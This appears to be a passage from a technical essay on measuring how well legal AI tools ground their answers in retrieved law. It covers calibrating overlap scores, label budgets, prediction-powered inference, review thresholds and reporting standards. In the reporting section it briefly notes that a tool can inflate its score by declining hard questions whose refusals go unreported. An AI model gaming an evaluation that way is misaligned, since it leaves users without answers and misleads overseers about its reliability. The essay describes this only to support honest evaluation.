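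Some changes in the law have no clear date to store. A new statute can repeal an old one without mentioning it if the two are incompatible. De Martim argues that a system should flag such cases for human interpretation unless an authority has already recognised the repeal.

Checking jurisdiction is simple if each passage is labelled with its jurisdiction and the user has said where they are, but users often don't say. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that a model's guess about the jurisdiction depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent. It is safer to design the system to ask the user.

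To check a passage's authority, a program can read the court's rank from a database, and it can label dissents if the developer kept track of them when splitting the judgments into passages. But it can't determine from a judgment's text whether a later court overruled that judgment. Lawyers look this up in commercial services called citators. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether language models can classify how later cases treat a precedent.

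An earlier test suggests that this is difficult even when the overruling is stated explicitly. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of 236 US Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each had overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named all of them for 73% of the decisions. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882, of which there were just 17. Current models would probably do better, but a citator is still the more sensible source for a live tool.

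A program can only partly ensure that the retrieved law is complete. It can fetch the opening clause of a provision, the neighbouring paragraphs and any sections the provision refers to. Fetching these would have turned up the 60-day rule for appeals against a federal agency. But the program can't establish that no other statute or judgment matters.

When test questions come with cases annotated as relevant, a developer can measure what share of those cases the search finds. Zhao and colleagues' best configuration found 46% in its first ten results. This share is a rough guide, since a sound answer may need only some of the relevant cases.

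Another option is to write questions in pairs that differ in one legally important fact, such as whether the opponent is a private company or a federal agency. A program can then check whether the deadline given in the answer changes from 30 days to 60. Lawyers still have to write or review the pairs. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* recommends such variants and estimates that a benchmark of 250 questions in a narrow area would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

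## How to calibrate and report the score

The raw overlap score is a biased estimate of how much of an answer the retrieved passages support, even when the search finds the right law, because false acceptances and false rejections rarely cancel out. If lawyers label a sample of sentences, a developer can measure both error rates and correct the score for them.

### From an overlap score to an estimate of support

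A check's sensitivity is the share of supported sentences it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsupported sentences it rejects. Suppose lawyers label 200 sentences from a tool's earlier answers and find that the retrieved passages support 120 of them. If the check accepts 108 of those 120, its sensitivity is 0.90. If it rejects 40 of the 80 unsupported sentences, its specificity is 0.50.

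The developer then runs the check on 1,000 new sentences, and 780 pass. Some of these are supported sentences that the check rightly accepted, and the rest are false acceptances. If θ is the true share of supported sentences, then:

observed score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.78 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. If 700 of 1,000 sentences are supported, 630 of them pass, along with 150 of the 300 unsupported ones, which makes 780 passes, or 0.78.

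Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, but the algebra is the same for any check with a yes-or-no result.

With these error rates, the raw score is too high when the true share is below 0.83 and too low when it is above. It also understates differences. Because the denominator is 0.40, a true gain of ten points raises the raw score by only four. If a tool's raw score rises from 0.78 to 0.82, its true share has risen from 0.70 to 0.80.

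The correction applies only to the total. The developer now knows that about 300 of the 1,000 sentences lack support, but not which ones, and half of them are among the 780 that passed.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported sentences equally often. As J approaches 0, the correction magnifies small errors in the other numbers.

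In the 2024 benchmark from Trautmann and colleagues, the overlap check did barely better than chance. Its macro-recall was 0.509. Macro-recall is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives J, which was about 0.02. GPT-4o had a macro-recall of 0.763 and a J of about 0.53.

The counts that best fit the overlap check's published results imply a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.05. At those rates, the score would be 0.95 if no answer were grounded and 0.97 if every answer were. The formula would convert an observed score of 0.95 into an estimated grounded share of 0.03, and a score of 0.97 into an impossible 1.09. The score for a batch of 316 answers, the size of the test set, can easily move by two points by chance.

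These figures describe whole answers, and most sentences in the altered answers still had support. Correcting a sentence-overlap score requires error rates for sentences, which the benchmark doesn't provide. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor transaction agents, has a similar mismatch. It uses a detection rate for patterns of error in a formula for single conversational turns, and describes the resulting correction as only a rough order of magnitude.

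Too few labels can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a final figure, but the report should also give the original number, because a negative share is a clear sign that the error rates don't fit the data.

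### How many labels it takes

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed score on n sentences, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported sentences that the lawyers labelled. In the example, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, without the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend. An interval for the raw score alone would run from 0.75 to 0.81, which is much narrower but excludes the estimate of 0.70.

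Scoring more sentences helps little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. To get within five points either way, the developer would need about 1,250 labels with the same mix of supported and unsupported sentences, even with unlimited sentences to score. If the lawyers instead labelled a random sample of the new sentences and reported the share that were supported, about 320 labels would be enough.

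Lee and colleagues compare, in general, calibrating a check with using the same labels for a direct estimate. If the check's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before calibration can do better. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, was good enough. They also give an example in which 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 0.1, but the example is favourable because the corrected estimate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

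Unsupported sentences are usually less common than supported ones. If they make up 30% of the total, lawyers have to read about 330 randomly chosen sentences to find 100 of them. Searching only the sentences that the check rejected would be quicker, but it would ruin the estimate because every unsupported sentence found that way is one the check got right.

The variance formula also treats sentences as independent, but sentences in one answer share the same passages and often the same mistake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles this by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the error rates each time. A legal developer could do the same with whole answers.

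### Combining new labels with the score

If lawyers have labelled a random sample of the current system's sentences, the overlap score can still add some information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the score on the unlabelled sentences and subtract the check's average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = score on unlabelled sentences − (score on labelled sentences − share that lawyers found supported)

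Suppose that, of 200 labelled sentences, the check accepts 160 and the lawyers find support for 146. The average error is 0.80 − 0.73 = 0.07, and subtracting it from an observed score of 0.78 gives 0.71. This correction doesn't divide by J, so the estimate doesn't become extreme when the check is poor.

A poor check can still make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the check's verdicts, which falls to almost zero if they are uninformative. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for 200 random labels, 1,000 unlabelled sentences and a true share of 0.70. The stronger check has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95.

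| Method | Overlap check from the example | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±14.4 points | ±4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points | ±3.7 points |

The lawyers' labels provide nearly all of the precision with the overlap check, but every method improves on the labels alone with the stronger check. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

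The one advantage of the older Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can reuse old labels when the share of supported sentences changes. In the first example, the lawyers found support for 60% of the old sentences, and the check accepted 74% of them. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that 14-point error from the new score and get 0.64 instead of 0.70. It needs labelled sentences with the same mix as the new ones, while the Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the check's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

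In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) applied prediction-powered inference to answers written from retrieved text. With 200 labels per dataset, they estimated the share of faithful answers as 47.8% on one dataset (true figure 45.8%) and 83.5% on another (true figure 85.9%). Errors of that size would be ordinary with 200 labels and no judge, so this is weak evidence for the method. They found that the method needed at least 150 labels and noted that law may require expert annotators.

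### Why error rates have to be measured again

An overlap check's sensitivity depends heavily on how the model writes. Suppose the developer changes the prompt to ask for plain language, and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 because the model paraphrases more. If specificity stays at 0.50 and the passages still support 70% of the sentences, the raw score falls to 0.57. Correcting this score with the old error rates would give an estimated true share of 0.18, and the developer would probably abandon the new prompt even though it had not reduced the share of supported sentences.

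*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which borrowed error rates made a comparison worse. On biology questions from a general benchmark, an LLM judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

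On mathematics questions, the same judge had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, so the subject mattered too. J could easily differ between legal fields as well, because answers about tax rates tend to repeat figures from the statute, while answers about housing often explain the statute in plain words for a tenant. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows separate estimates for different parts of a test set, which in law would mean separate labels for each field.

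Changing an LLM judge's prompt is another reason to measure again. *RAGAL* (2026), which describes a support assistant at a government agency, reports an apparent hallucination rate of 60% that was caused by the judge's instructions. The judge compared the assistant's answers with what human staff had done, and penalised the assistant for proposing a fix instead of carrying it out. A person found the problem by reading 20 verdicts. A sample that small can reveal a serious problem but can't establish an error rate.

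### Turning the score into a decision about one sentence

A developer also has to decide which sentences a lawyer should read. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, written with banks in mind, proposes a two-stage method. In the first stage, the developer fits a curve, such as a logistic regression, that converts each score into the probability that a human would call the text grounded.

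The next stage uses conformal prediction to find sentences whose probability is too uncertain to act on. For each sentence in a fresh labelled sample, the program calculates 1 minus the probability of the label the human chose. It then finds roughly the 90th percentile of these results. If that value is 0.70, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A sentence with a 0.85 probability of being supported keeps only "supported". One with a probability of 0.55 keeps both labels, so it goes to a reviewer.

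This gives a principled cut-off for review, but the 90% is an average over all sentences, and it holds only if new sentences resemble the labelled ones. The method also can't separate sentences with the same score. In the tenancy example, the correct notice rule and the sentence that reversed the signature rule both had a containment of 1.00. They would get the same high probability, so neither would go to a lawyer for review.

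### Scoring a verbatim copy

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) proposes an easy control for tests of this kind: score the text given to the model as if it were the answer. O'Hare tested ten models on 510 questions, counting how many of the expected names appeared in their answers. The average score rose from 26.5% without retrieved text to about 92% with it. A verbatim copy of that text scored 96.4%, more than any of the models.

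The control shows how much of a result copying alone could achieve, but not that the models only copied, because a model that used reasoning to reach a name already in the text would get the same score.

An answer copied from the retrieved text should get a sentence-overlap score of exactly 1.00. A lower score means the program is splitting or normalising the two texts differently, so this control tests the software. It is more informative for scores that don't count shared words directly. RePASs would have failed it before the RIRAG-2025 competition began, because pasted passages scored higher than answers by the regulator's own experts.

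O'Hare also gave a model the text retrieved for a different question. A developer can adapt this by scoring each answer against passages retrieved for another question in the same field. This baseline measures how much overlap comes from stock legal phrases. If an answer's score against its own passages is only slightly higher, it is poor evidence that those passages support the answer.

### A workable sequence of checks

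Overlap is more useful for finding evidence than for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. A legal tool could combine the checks as follows:

1. **Verify quotations.** A program looks for every passage in quotation marks in the original source, allowing for marked omissions and bracketed changes. It flags any quotation that it can't find.
2. **Locate candidate passages.** For each remaining sentence, overlap ranks the retrieved passages. The program keeps the best few, along with neighbouring text and definitions, and adds passages found by embeddings in case the sentence is a paraphrase. No sentence passes or fails at this step.
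3. **Check entailment.** A model decides whether the candidates support the sentence, contradict it or leave it open. It must quote the words it relied on, and a program confirms that they appear in the passage.
4. **Send some sentences to a lawyer.** These include any that the checks dispute and any whose error could cost someone a right, a home or a deadline.

The sentence that changed "may" to "must" in section 188 of the Housing Act still had a containment of 1.00. The high overlap only helps the program find the right subsection, and the entailment check may then detect the change. If it does, the sentence goes to a lawyer. It should go to one anyway, because it is advice to a homeless person about what the council has to do.

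Requiring a quotation in step 3 catches some careless verdicts. O'Hare required an LLM judge to quote the answer it was assessing in each of 281 verdicts, and a program found the quoted words in the answer for 252 of them. When O'Hare asked again about the other 29, the judge supplied a valid quotation for 11 and reported that there was none for 18.

The evidence for combining exact matching with entailment is modest. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, compared both methods with human verdicts on 3,000 answers to general questions. An entailment model's verdicts agreed with the human ones on 83.6% of the answers, and adding a flag for an exact match raised this to 84.5%. Both methods compared the answers with reference answers, not retrieved passages. No published study seems to have tested the full sequence on legal answers.

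A developer who uses this sequence of checks should measure the sensitivity and specificity of the whole sequence rather than multiply the rates for each step, because the steps' errors are related. If step 2 misses the governing passage, for example, step 3 can't recover it. Lawyers should also read a random sample of the sentences that passed every check, since that is the only way to find errors that all the checks miss.

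### What a report should state

Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is raw or corrected, where the error rates came from, and what the confidence interval covers. A sentence-overlap score needs a few more details, because it depends heavily on how the program computes it. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap function | Measure, run length and normalisation | Word containment, lower case, no stemming |
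| Threshold | Value and how the developer chose it | 0.7, from 150 other labelled sentences |
| Sentence splitter | Software version and treatment of citations, lists and boilerplate | Legal splitter, version 2; citations and disclaimers removed |
| Passages | Number retrieved, and whether pooled | Best match among five |
| Copy share | Share of sentences with at least half their words in shared five-word runs | 41% |
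| Refusals | Number, and whether they count towards the score | 30 of 230 questions; not counted |
| Error rates | Counts, and the model, prompt and legal field they came from | Accepted 108 of 120 supported; rejected 40 of 80 unsupported; housing law, current model and prompt |
| Result | Raw score, corrected share and interval | 0.78 raw; 0.70 corrected (0.56 to 0.84) |

The copy share helps a reader judge whether a higher score came from better-supported sentences or from more quotation. Refusals should be reported separately because "The documents do not answer this question" would fail an overlap check even when it is true. But if the developer excludes refusals from the score without reporting them, a tool can raise its score by declining hard questions.

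A report that compares two versions of a tool should use separate error rates for each version and give an interval for the difference between the versions. With intervals as wide as the one in the example, a gain of a few points does not show that the new version is better.
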